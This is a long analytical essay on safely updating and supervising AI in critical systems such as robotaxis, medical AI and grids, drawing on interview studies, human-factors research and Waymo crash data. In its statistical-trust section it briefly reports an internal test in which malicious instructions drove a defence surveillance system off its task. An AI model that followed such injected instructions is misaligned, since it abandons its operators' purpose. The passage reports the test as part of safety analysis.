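Both studies are good evidence that some models need updating, but not that they should update themselves. Engineers could have retrained the kidney models offline every year. In Michigan, a model that learned in service might have adapted faster, or it might have learned from a few weeks of unusual patients and become worse. The hospital's staff noticed the problem with the actual model and switched it off, which was safe because doctors could still diagnose sepsis without it.

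The choice between freezing and updating depends on how fast a model loses accuracy, how often updates go wrong and how quickly someone notices and reverses a bad one. Suppose the X-ray software misses 8% of collapsed lungs when new, and the figure rises by 0.2 percentage points a month as hospitals change their equipment. If the company freezes the software for a year, it will miss an average of 9.2%. If a successful update every month brings the rate back to 8%, the average will be 8.1%. Suppose also that a bad update adds 15 percentage points to the miss rate until someone reverses it. If that takes a month, monthly updates are better on average as long as fewer than about 7% of them are bad. If it takes six months, the limit falls to about 1%.

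A flight-control system is a much worse candidate for frequent updates. The aerodynamics of an undamaged aircraft hardly change from year to year, so there is little decay to correct, and one bad update could kill everyone on board before anyone could reverse it. The decision is harder for a pedestrian detector, because a mistake can be fatal but streets also fill with new things, such as electric scooters. It is better to retrain the detector offline and test each version against limits set in advance than to freeze it permanently or let it learn on the road.

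## How do organisations manage the two demands day to day?

A carmaker that regularly retrains its pedestrian detector has to keep producing new versions and be willing to stop one from being released. Organisations give these two jobs to different units, do them at different times, or expect the same people to do both. All three arrangements usually depend on someone reviewing the AI's work, and experiments show that reviewers miss many of its mistakes.

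Management researchers call a lasting conflict between two necessary demands a *tension*, a word Holmberg and Lakemond use in the title of their 2025 paper. Interview studies have found such conflicts where organisations use digital technology in critical work. Tóth, Sklyar and colleagues identified eight from 56 interviews in aerospace and shipping (*Tensions in digital servitization through a paradox lens*, 2022). SIQ's *Paradoxical tensions during industry 4.0 integration within health care* (2025) reports six from 32 interviews at two Swedish healthcare organisations, including one between automating work and keeping staff involved in it. Neither study was specifically about autonomous AI, and interviews can't establish which way of handling a tension leads to fewer accidents.

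### Four grounds for trusting AI

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026). In March and April 2026, teams in Sweden, Italy and the United States interviewed 18 senior practitioners from fields including telecoms, defence, cars, banking and government. The interviewees largely agreed that a trustworthy system consistently does what it should and nothing else. They disagreed about how to establish that, and the researchers sorted their answers into four kinds of trust.

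*Operational trust* comes from measuring results in use. A company that plans airline crews' schedules already relied on optimisation software whose reasoning users could not see, and the company's development lead judges generative AI by its outcomes too. He finds AI most valuable when an airline is recovering from a disruption, because planners see within seconds whether a solution works, whereas faults in a monthly schedule take weeks to appear. Operational trust is unsuitable for a function whose first serious failure could kill someone.

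*Engineering trust* comes from breaking a system into parts and testing them in stages. A consultant on underwater robots described a customer who wanted an operator to press a button and send the robot on a mission. The consultant divided that request into about 250 parts, each of which needed serious work. An architect of driver-assistance systems was much less confident about his own industry, saying it has no methods for showing that AI meets his target of one failure in 100 million hours.

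*Statistical trust* means accepting that outputs vary, provided they stay within agreed limits. An architect of defence surveillance systems suggested that an agent could try 100 times until it found an answer within the margin of error. This works only if something can recognise a good answer. Suppose that one attempt in 20 is acceptable. The chance of at least one acceptable answer in 100 attempts is 1 - 0.95^100, or about 99.4%. But if the checker accepts every good answer and 2% of the bad ones, and the agent stops at the first answer accepted, the chance that this answer is good is only

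0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 72%

The architect's team also has to watch for gradual changes in the system's behaviour. In an internal test, someone used malicious instructions to make the system "talk about puppies instead of ships". The team could only fix this with a full reset, which erased everything the system had learned.

In *containment-based trust*, an organisation treats the model as untrustworthy and relies on the design of the system around it. At a national government's digital service, the model never receives citizens' raw personal data. This allowed about 94% of development staff to use AI tools daily while the organisation was still writing its policies. Containment can be expensive because it may require duplicate models and separate data stores. It also protects only against the harms its designers chose to block, so a model that has no access to a citizen's name can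 still give that citizen wrong advice about a benefit.

Bosch and colleagues propose that organisations get into trouble when they give AI more authority than their testing, data, containment and human oversight can support. Having more safeguards than that authority requires creates "unnecessary friction". This *alignment hypothesis* is plausible, but nobody has tested it. After an accident, it would also be easy to conclude that the organisation must have been misaligned, so a fair test would rate organisations first and then count their incidents. The researchers' partial example of friction is a bank that combines strong controls with very limited uses of AI, but the bank had deliberately accepted delays in return for lower risk. Showing that this friction was unnecessary would require an estimate of the harm the controls prevented.

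The sample leans towards large organisations and people willing to talk about their practices. Many of the interviews also concern AI that helps write software, where a person can inspect the result before anyone uses it. The interviews provide less evidence about AI that controls a machine.

### Dividing the work between units

*Digital Innovation in Complex Systems* (Lakemond and Holmberg, 2018) describes how Saab separates changeable software from flight-critical software and partly divides its organisation to match. A telecoms architect in the interview study applies the same idea to AI tools, and wants one AI system to write code and an independent one to write the checks on it. A company that does this has to build and maintain two systems, and it needs people who understand how the parts fit together.

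Such people are harder to find when the units belong to different organisations. In *Generating Architectural Knowledge in Digital Innovation Networks*, Bumann (2024) followed two networks of organisations over time, and much of his research concerned AI for use at sea. He says they needed *architectural knowledge*, which is knowledge of how components work together to serve a purpose in a particular setting. For an established product, an experienced firm can supply much of this knowledge at the start. Bumann found that in digital projects, partners may discover useful combinations and new requirements only while building the system. They therefore have to revise their shared understanding faster, and across a wider range of expertise, than in other projects.

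One paper in his thesis describes the resulting tension as one between "leveraging generativity" and "bounding innovation". A network that fixes the design too early loses the unexpected possibilities that were a reason to collaborate. If it leaves the design open too long, its members may build parts for different products.

Bumann, a former ship's officer, also recalls a developer of electronic charts telling a project meeting that most nautical officers were "not the brightest", so the system had to be easy to use. Bumann agreed that it should be easy to use, but developers with such a low opinion of officers may never ask them what they know about navigation. A hazard analysis would then lack the knowledge of the people who face the hazards. The thesis examines how networks create knowledge, so it cannot show whether their products were safer as a result.

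Yu, Lakemond and Holmberg's 2025 case study, *Fluid Boundaries in Emerging Complex Intelligent Systems*, describes another arrangement for systems whose members come and go. A stable core and a shared mission let different systems join and regroup. People and AI check each other, each system that joins has to meet safety requirements, and people oversee the whole. The core gives newcomers something fixed to connect to, but it also limits what they can contribute, because changing the core affects all the other members.

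### Taking turns

Organisations can also alternate between changing a system and testing it. The underwater-robot consultant wanted a cycle of controlled tests after each increase in a robot's autonomy, before the next increase. Engineers once extended the autonomy of a $5 million robot without repeating the tests. In a later trial, still in a controlled environment, the robot went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its automatic shut-off.

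Alternating between the two demands takes time, which explains why people skip phases. If a test cycle takes two weeks, testing ten small extensions a year separately takes 20 weeks. The engineers can save time by testing several extensions together, but if the robot then fails, they won't know which extension caused the failure. An organisation that relies on alternation therefore needs someone who can refuse to start the next phase, preferably someone whose bonus does not depend on when that phase starts.

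The driver-assistance architect plans to collect evidence across four or five releases instead of completing the proof for each one. This suits continuous development, but drivers will use the early releases while the evidence is incomplete. A carmaker could more easily justify that for a function with little control over the car, such as a lane-departure warning, than for one that steers.

### Asking the same people to do both

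The bank in the interview study requires a person in the loop for every AI system. The model suggests a solution, and an employee decides whether it is good. This arrangement needs no separate unit or waiting period, and the employee may know things about the customer that the model does not. But the employee has to work quickly and be sceptical at the same time.

AI makes this harder by producing work faster than people can review it. Suppose a team writes 5,000 lines of code a week and can carefully review 6,000. If AI triples its output to 15,000 lines, the reviewers must either delay the other 9,000 or let them through with little or no scrutiny. The team can hire more reviewers, but several interviewees worried that AI was also reducing the supply of them. One said that senior engineers were becoming more productive but juniors less effective, because juniors lack the experience to judge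 the AI's output. If companies stop training juniors for this reason, they will eventually run out of seniors. The bank's representative was concerned that employees who leave their thinking to AI lose the ability to criticise it.

Bosch and colleagues placed most of the organisations in the lowest two of five levels for maintaining employees' skills. They based these ratings on interviews and did not measure anyone's skill, so the ratings are better evidence of practitioners' fears than of how much skill they have lost.

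### High-reliability organisations

In the 1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that did dangerous work with remarkably few accidents, including US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control. The researchers called them *high-reliability organisations*. *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), by Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini, describes how such organisations change their way of working with the pace of events. People follow rank and procedure in quiet periods, but when the pace rises, authority moves to those with the most relevant skill, whatever their rank. The carriers seemed to meet the opposite demands Perrow had described by having the same crew switch between these two ways of working.

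Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe condensed this research into five practices in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). A robotaxi company might apply them as follows:

- *Preoccupation with failure*: staff investigate a near miss as carefully as a crash.
- *Reluctance to simplify*: they do not record "unnecessary braking" and "missed pedestrian" together as two errors.
- *Sensitivity to operations*: managers know what the cars are doing today, as well as last quarter's averages.
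- *Commitment to resilience*: engineers rehearse restoring the previous software before they need to.
- *Deference to expertise*: a remote assistant who sees cars passing school buses can halt the service without waiting for a director.

Gene Rochlin, La Porte and Karlene Roberts reported in 1987 that even the lowest-ranking person on an aircraft carrier's deck had both the authority and the duty to suspend flight operations on seeing a danger.

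The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich applied these ideas to AI in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018). He argued that an AI system always operates within an organisation, where people can misuse a reliable model or ignore its warnings. In high-risk applications, he said, the people and the AI must therefore function together as a high-reliability organisation. The AI would have to take part in the five practices, for example by recognising when it is uncertain and looking for signs of failure. Dietterich concluded that organisations that cannot meet this standard should not deploy AI where mistakes could be catastrophic.

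A good model is dangerous in a careless organisation, as Uber's test programme in Tempe showed with a mediocre model, but the standard of high reliability is hard to apply. No regulator has an accepted test for it, and a good accident record proves little for a new company. The original researchers also chose organisations for their good records and did not compare them with similar organisations that had more accidents, so they could not tell which practices explained those records. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) found a history of close calls in the US command of nuclear weapons, which had looked exceptionally reliable from outside.

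Nancy Leveson and colleagues raised a more specific objection in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), arguing that the theory came from organisations whose technology was fairly stable and well understood. A carrier crew can refine a landing procedure through thousands of repetitions. But if a remote assistant needs three weeks to learn what a robotaxi's software tends to get wrong, and the company replaces the software every week, the assistant's knowledge will always be out of date.

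After a major retraining, nobody has experience with the new model. Carriers also cope with constant change, because sailors keep leaving and new ones must learn the work, but the newcomers learn from colleagues who already know the equipment. The five practices are still likely to help an AI company notice trouble sooner, because they are meant for finding surprises, which matter more in a changing system. But they are weak grounds for expecting a carrier's accident record. Less frequent releases, with a note to operators on what has changed, would bring the company closer to the conditions in which the theory arose.

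### Why people are poor supervisors

All 18 practitioners came from organisations that still rely heavily on human review. A *human in the loop* approves the AI's output before it takes effect, while a *human on the loop* watches the AI act and intervenes when necessary. Many interviewees expected to move from the first arrangement to the second as their confidence grew. The law in the defence architect's country requires a person to remain responsible for lethal decisions, whatever the technology can do.

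The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the weakness of this arrangement in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate a task because the machine does it better than a person, and then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. The operator gets little practice but has to take over in the most difficult situations, when the machine has failed. After about half an hour, people also do badly at watching a screen on which almost nothing happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need help, may require the greatest investment in training.

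Later studies support much of her argument. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall. The fall is still worrying because the doctors were experienced and it came within months.

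People can also make mistakes by trusting a machine's advice too much, which is called *automation bias*. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced group classified 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced group fell from 80% to 20%. The experiment shows that a qualified reviewer is not an independent check once they have seen the AI's answer. The results can't be used to estimate how many patients would suffer, because the researchers planted far more errors than a good system would make.

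General training in AI may not solve this. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed written cases with optional advice from a language model. Doctors who received error-free advice averaged 85%, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in half the cases averaged 73%.

Rare faults are easier to miss. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. If reviewers of an AI system behaved the same way, they would miss a larger share of its faults as the system improved. They would miss 160 of the 1,000 faults if 10% of 10,000 outputs were faulty, and 30 of the 100 faults if 1% were. The improved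 system would still be safer overall, but a company that assumed its reviewers would go on catching 84% of faults would expect only 16 to get through, about half the true number.

### How long does it take to take over?

Someone who supervises a moving machine has to intervene in time. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of drivers resuming control from an automated car. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers holding a phone or tablet took longer. At 108 km/h, a car travels 81 metres in 2.7 seconds and 600 metres in 20 seconds.

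Average takeover times hide the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety. In a simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017), 26 drivers under no time pressure took between about 2 and 26 seconds to take back control. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers then needed 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering, long enough to travel more than a kilometre at motorway speed. Most of this research used simulators, where a crash can't injure anyone and participants expect something to happen, so drivers on a dull commute might be slower.

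A carmaker cannot rely on the driver to deal with a hazard that appears two seconds ahead. The car has to respond automatically, using a runtime monitor or some other protection. A driver can help when the car gives a minute's notice that it is approaching roadworks it cannot handle.

### What makes supervision work better?

Reviewers are more independent if they commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two other ways of making people think first, with 199 participants. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explaining the AI's recommendation did, but they did not eliminate it. Participants liked the most effective designs least. A hospital that adopted one would also lose some of the time AI was supposed to save, so these designs make more sense for cancer diagnoses than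 for appointment reminders.

Organisations can keep reviewers alert by planting faults for them to find. Airport security systems do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Screeners learn at once whether they caught each one, and the airport learns how many they miss. A robotaxi company could similarly send its remote assistants recorded scenes with known answers. If assistants misidentified 5% of stopped school buses, the company would know before a car drove past one on an assistant's advice, as happened in Austin. The planted scenes have to look real, and they must never cause an actual car to move.

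In a 1996 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy, people monitored an automated system better after doing its task by hand for ten minutes. Hospitals could schedule some colonoscopies without AI to give doctors similar practice. Doctors might miss growths in those sessions that the AI would have found, so the hospital has to weigh a small immediate loss against having doctors who are less able to notice when the AI fails.

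None of this helps a supervisor who has too much to watch or no power to act. An assistant responsible for 30 cars cannot give any of them continuous attention, and if five need help at once, four must wait. The company can calculate how often this will happen from the rate of requests and the time each takes, but a fault in a new software release may cause many cars to need help at the same moment. The cars need a safe way to wait, and the assistant needs permission to take them all off the road.

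## Can generativity make a critical system safer?

More generativity need not make a system less safe. Partitions, monitors, approved change plans and human reviewers are all used to contain generativity as a danger, but a system that can do only what its designers listed is also dangerous when something happens that they left out. The crash record of Waymo's robotaxis is good evidence that a system with behavioural generativity can be safer than the human drivers it replaces, but much weaker evidence that generativity is the reason.

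### Requisite variety

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby made the theoretical case for adaptability in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). By his *law of requisite variety*, a controller needs at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances that call for different ones. Suppose that D disturbances would all lead to different outcomes under any one response. A controller with R responses then cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below D/R.

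Suppose a power grid can suddenly lose 100, 200, 300, 400, 500 or 600 megawatts of supply. A controller that always starts 100 megawatts of backup leaves six possible shortfalls, from 0 to 500 megawatts. If it can start either 100 or 400 megawatts, it can limit the shortfall to 0, 100 or 200, or 6/2 = 3 outcomes. Only a controller with six responses can always bring the shortfall to zero. If the grid then loses 700 megawatts, which nobody planned for, even that controller leaves it 100 megawatts short. An engineer who persuades a steelworks to shut down a furnace adds a seventh response.

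The law doesn't require the responses to come from generativity. A written rule to start as much backup power as the grid has lost covers a loss of any size, as long as there is enough backup. Generativity matters for disturbances that the rule does not cover. Many disturbances also call for the same response. For the laboratory rover that Nesti's team tested, stopping was the right response to both a wall and a thrown box, so its fallback needed very little variety, less than an aircraft's needs.

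A controller also has to choose well among its responses. Suppose the grid can tolerate a mismatch of 200 megawatts in either direction. The controller with two responses can handle all six losses. A learned controller with six responses has more variety, but it would be less safe if it matched the loss exactly 95% of the time and occasionally started 600 megawatts after a loss of 100. Cruise's robotaxi had a similar problem, since a car that could only stay still after a crash would not have dragged the woman who was underneath it.

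### Adapting near the limits

David Woods, a founder of resilience engineering, uses the term *graceful extensibility* for a system's ability to extend its capacity when surprises push it towards the limits of what it can handle. A brittle system works well up to those limits and then suddenly fails. Since every system has finite resources, Woods argues that it must detect when it is running out of ways to respond and get help from elsewhere before it has none left.

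Waymo's service reached such a limit in December 2025, when it could not adapt to a San Francisco power cut that put hundreds of traffic lights out of action at once. The cars' software could adapt to a dark signal by treating it as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes sent remote staff requests for confirmation. The requests came in faster than staff could answer them, some cars held up traffic, and Waymo suspended the service.

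A literature review co-written by Henriqson found that resilience engineers usually justify their work by pointing to the complexity of modern systems. They consider these systems inherently risky, so they think success depends on the ability to adapt as risks emerge. This is a good reason to expect adaptability to help, but it does not measure how much it has helped.

Search and rescue is a natural place to look for such benefits, because every search is different. Yu, Lakemond and Holmberg published a case study of its resilience in 2024. A hypothetical search illustrates what AI and autonomous vehicles could add. Four drones must search 20 square kilometres of hillside, and each can cover 5 in an hour. If one fails at the start, a fixed plan leaves a quarter of the hillside unsearched, but if the other three can divide its area between them, they finish the whole search only 20 minutes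 late.

The same drones could also put the search at risk. If their shared software rarely recognises a person lying under trees, all of them will report the woods as clear, and the rescuers may search elsewhere. A drone that plans a new route on its own might fly into the path of the rescue helicopter. The rescuers could reduce these dangers by sending people to check the woods and by keeping the drones below a fixed altitude.

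Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, doubt that AI will adapt well when it matters most, because it learns to handle ordinary variation. They argue that in a truly novel situation it may do nothing, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. They would let software balance a grid's load within milliseconds, because people are too slow, but require a person's approval before it restores service after a failure. In a crisis, people would set the goals and limits. Sharma and Pursiainen accept that stress and too much information also impair human judgement. Their paper is a conceptual argument and does not test whether this division of work leads to fewer failures.

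### Do driverless cars crash less?

Driverless cars provide the best statistics on an adaptable system in a critical role. Waymo's own researchers wrote the main peer-reviewed comparisons. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues reported in 2024 that over 7.1 million miles without a human driver, Waymo's cars had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers would have had. Their follow-up, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

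The most useful independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. Its preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same urban areas between 2021 and 2024. It excludes freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate.

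Companies must report far smaller collisions than most drivers would mention to the police. The researchers therefore read the reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person might have reported. That left 64 Waymo crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
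| All types | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Hitting the vehicle in front | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| Side-on or angled collision | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.59 |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.40 |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

The overall 68% reduction in crashes is very unlikely to be due to chance. The results for pedestrians and cyclists are too uncertain to show a difference.

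In newer figures covering 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark. The reduction is 96% for collisions between vehicles at intersections, 93% for crashes with pedestrians and 86% for crashes with cyclists, but only 48% for rear-end collisions. The smaller rear-end reduction fits the IIHS finding that Waymo's cars rarely hit the vehicle in front but other drivers still hit them from behind.

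The size of the reduction depends heavily on the benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues used 1.27. Waymo increases the police figures to allow for unreported crashes, which accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Much of the remaining difference is probably because Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, while IIHS averaged over a wider urban area. Waymo calculates a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, and the IIHS rates imply about 76%. Both reductions are large, but a company that chooses its own benchmark can considerably change the headline figure.

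Insurance claims don't depend on what people report to the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo over 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general. Compared with people driving newer cars, which have more safety technology, the reductions were still 86% and 90%.

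Empty cars make the injury figures look better, and 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint covering all companies that report driverless crashes, found that 28% of the more serious driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of human ones. The share was 44% when the driverless car was occupied, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap, though occupied cars may also take different routes at different times, which could explain part of that difference. Waymo points out that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in its car, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated fell by 82% too. An empty car protects the person who would otherwise have been in it, but that doesn't mean the software drives better.

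Deaths are still too rare to show whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. The cars had no fatal crashes in the IIHS sample, but human drivers would have had only about one. A fleet no safer than human drivers would therefore have had a one in three chance of having none. Over 271 million miles, the human rate would produce about six fatal crashes. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, so even a record of two would not show an improvement with the usual 95% confidence. Waymo says it has too few miles to compare deaths separately. Its total is now close to the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation, but that calculation applies only if there are no deaths and the software stays the same throughout.

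### Is adaptable software the reason?

Comparing Waymo's safety record with that of human drivers cannot by itself show whether adaptability makes a system safer, because people are adaptable too. A human driver can follow a police officer's shouted directions or improvise a route through a flooded village, and can probably respond in more ways than a robotaxi. Researchers would have to compare Waymo's software with a more fixed system on the same streets to find out what adaptability contributes, but a car that followed only hand-written rules could hardly drive there at all.

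Some of the reduction probably comes from fixed rules. Waymo designs its cars to obey the speed limit, and software cannot be impaired by alcohol or distracted by a phone. These advantages would especially help avoid single-vehicle crashes and collisions with the car in front, which show some of the largest reductions in the IIHS study. The drop in intersection crashes may come more from learned perception and prediction, though a car that never runs a red light would avoid many of those crashes anyway. Most plausibly, learned components make city driving possible, and consistent rules provide much of the safety.

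Waymo's restricted operating areas explain some of its low crash rate, but probably not most of the difference from human drivers. Both sides of the IIHS comparison exclude freeways. Applying each city's human crash rate to Waymo's miles in that city still gives a reduction of about 67%, so Waymo's choice of cities made little difference. Its choice of streets could matter more. Nearly half of its crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Teoh and colleagues had no mileage figures by speed limit, so they could not correct for differences in street choice. Waymo's current cities also have little snow, so its record provides almost no evidence of how it would perform in a Minneapolis winter.

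Nobody can measure the contribution of remote staff separately, because all of these cars could ask for help. Waymo says remote assistance is part of the reason it has been able to expand safely. Slow expansion probably also helped. Waymo drove 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020, compared with 20.9 million in 2024, so early faults affected few people.

Frequent software updates may have made Waymo's cars safer, but the evidence is weak. In the IIHS data, Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. The drop could easily be due to chance, since it is based on 16 crashes in 2023 and 47 in 2024, and where Waymo drove also changed between the two years. Waymo's own totals combine many versions of the software, so a release that made the cars less safe might not show up in them.

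Other companies may not match these results, and they do not publish enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), institute president David Harkey warned that current data collection was not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

### When the average improves and the worst case gets worse

An adaptable system can reduce everyday accidents while making a rare disaster more likely. Thousands of robotaxis can share the same fault, as they did in Waymo's school-bus recall, whereas one driver's tiredness doesn't spread to every other driver.

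Suppose human drivers cause 11 deaths per billion miles, roughly the national rate RAND used, and a robotaxi fleet normally causes only 2. But once every 10 billion miles, an update makes cars across a region misread traffic signals, and 100 people die before the company can stop them. That adds an average of 10 deaths per billion miles, for a total of 12, so the fleet is slightly more dangerous than human drivers. Yet a company whose cars had driven 271 million miles would have less than a 3% chance of having had such an event, so its safety record would probably look excellent.

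These figures are invented, and no robotaxi company has had an accident anything like this. But the example shows why a good average cannot rule out such an accident. Staged releases and separate emergency braking make one less likely while still letting the cars adapt.

### The cost of delay

Withholding a safer system also harms people, although nobody can identify them individually. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, the association of US state highway safety offices, complained in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless but accept the deaths that human drivers cause.

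Based on the IIHS figures, human drivers would be involved in about 149 injury crashes over 100 million miles, and Waymo's cars in about 28. If Waymo's cars would have replaced that much human driving in a year, a year's delay means about 120 more involvements in injury crashes. The reduction is smaller if robotaxis add to traffic by driving empty or by attracting people who would have taken a train. Based on the IIHS rate for all crashes, the total number of crashes would rise if more than about three robotaxi miles replaced each mile of human driving.

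In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND estimated with a model that releasing self-driving cars only slightly safer than human drivers would generally save more lives than waiting years for nearly perfect ones. Waymo cites a RAND model of this kind to justify expanding now. But early release can also cause delay. Teoh and colleagues note that one notorious crash each was enough to shut down the Uber and Cruise programmes. Any company planning a risky launch should account for the possibility of such a shutdown.

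The argument also requires evidence that the system is safer. Waymo has that evidence for ordinary crashes on surface streets in its current cities. A new company with no record cannot rely on Waymo's evidence, and Waymo cannot assume that it applies to icy roads. Regulators can also restrict a system without withholding it entirely. If school mornings and afternoons made up 10% of a fleet's miles, keeping the cars off the road at those times would preserve roughly 90% of the benefit while engineers fixed a problem with school buses.

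The case for hurrying is much weaker in aviation, because fatal airline crashes are already rare. Delaying a slightly better autopilot by a year would lead to few deaths, while introducing a worse one could kill hundreds of people in a single crash.
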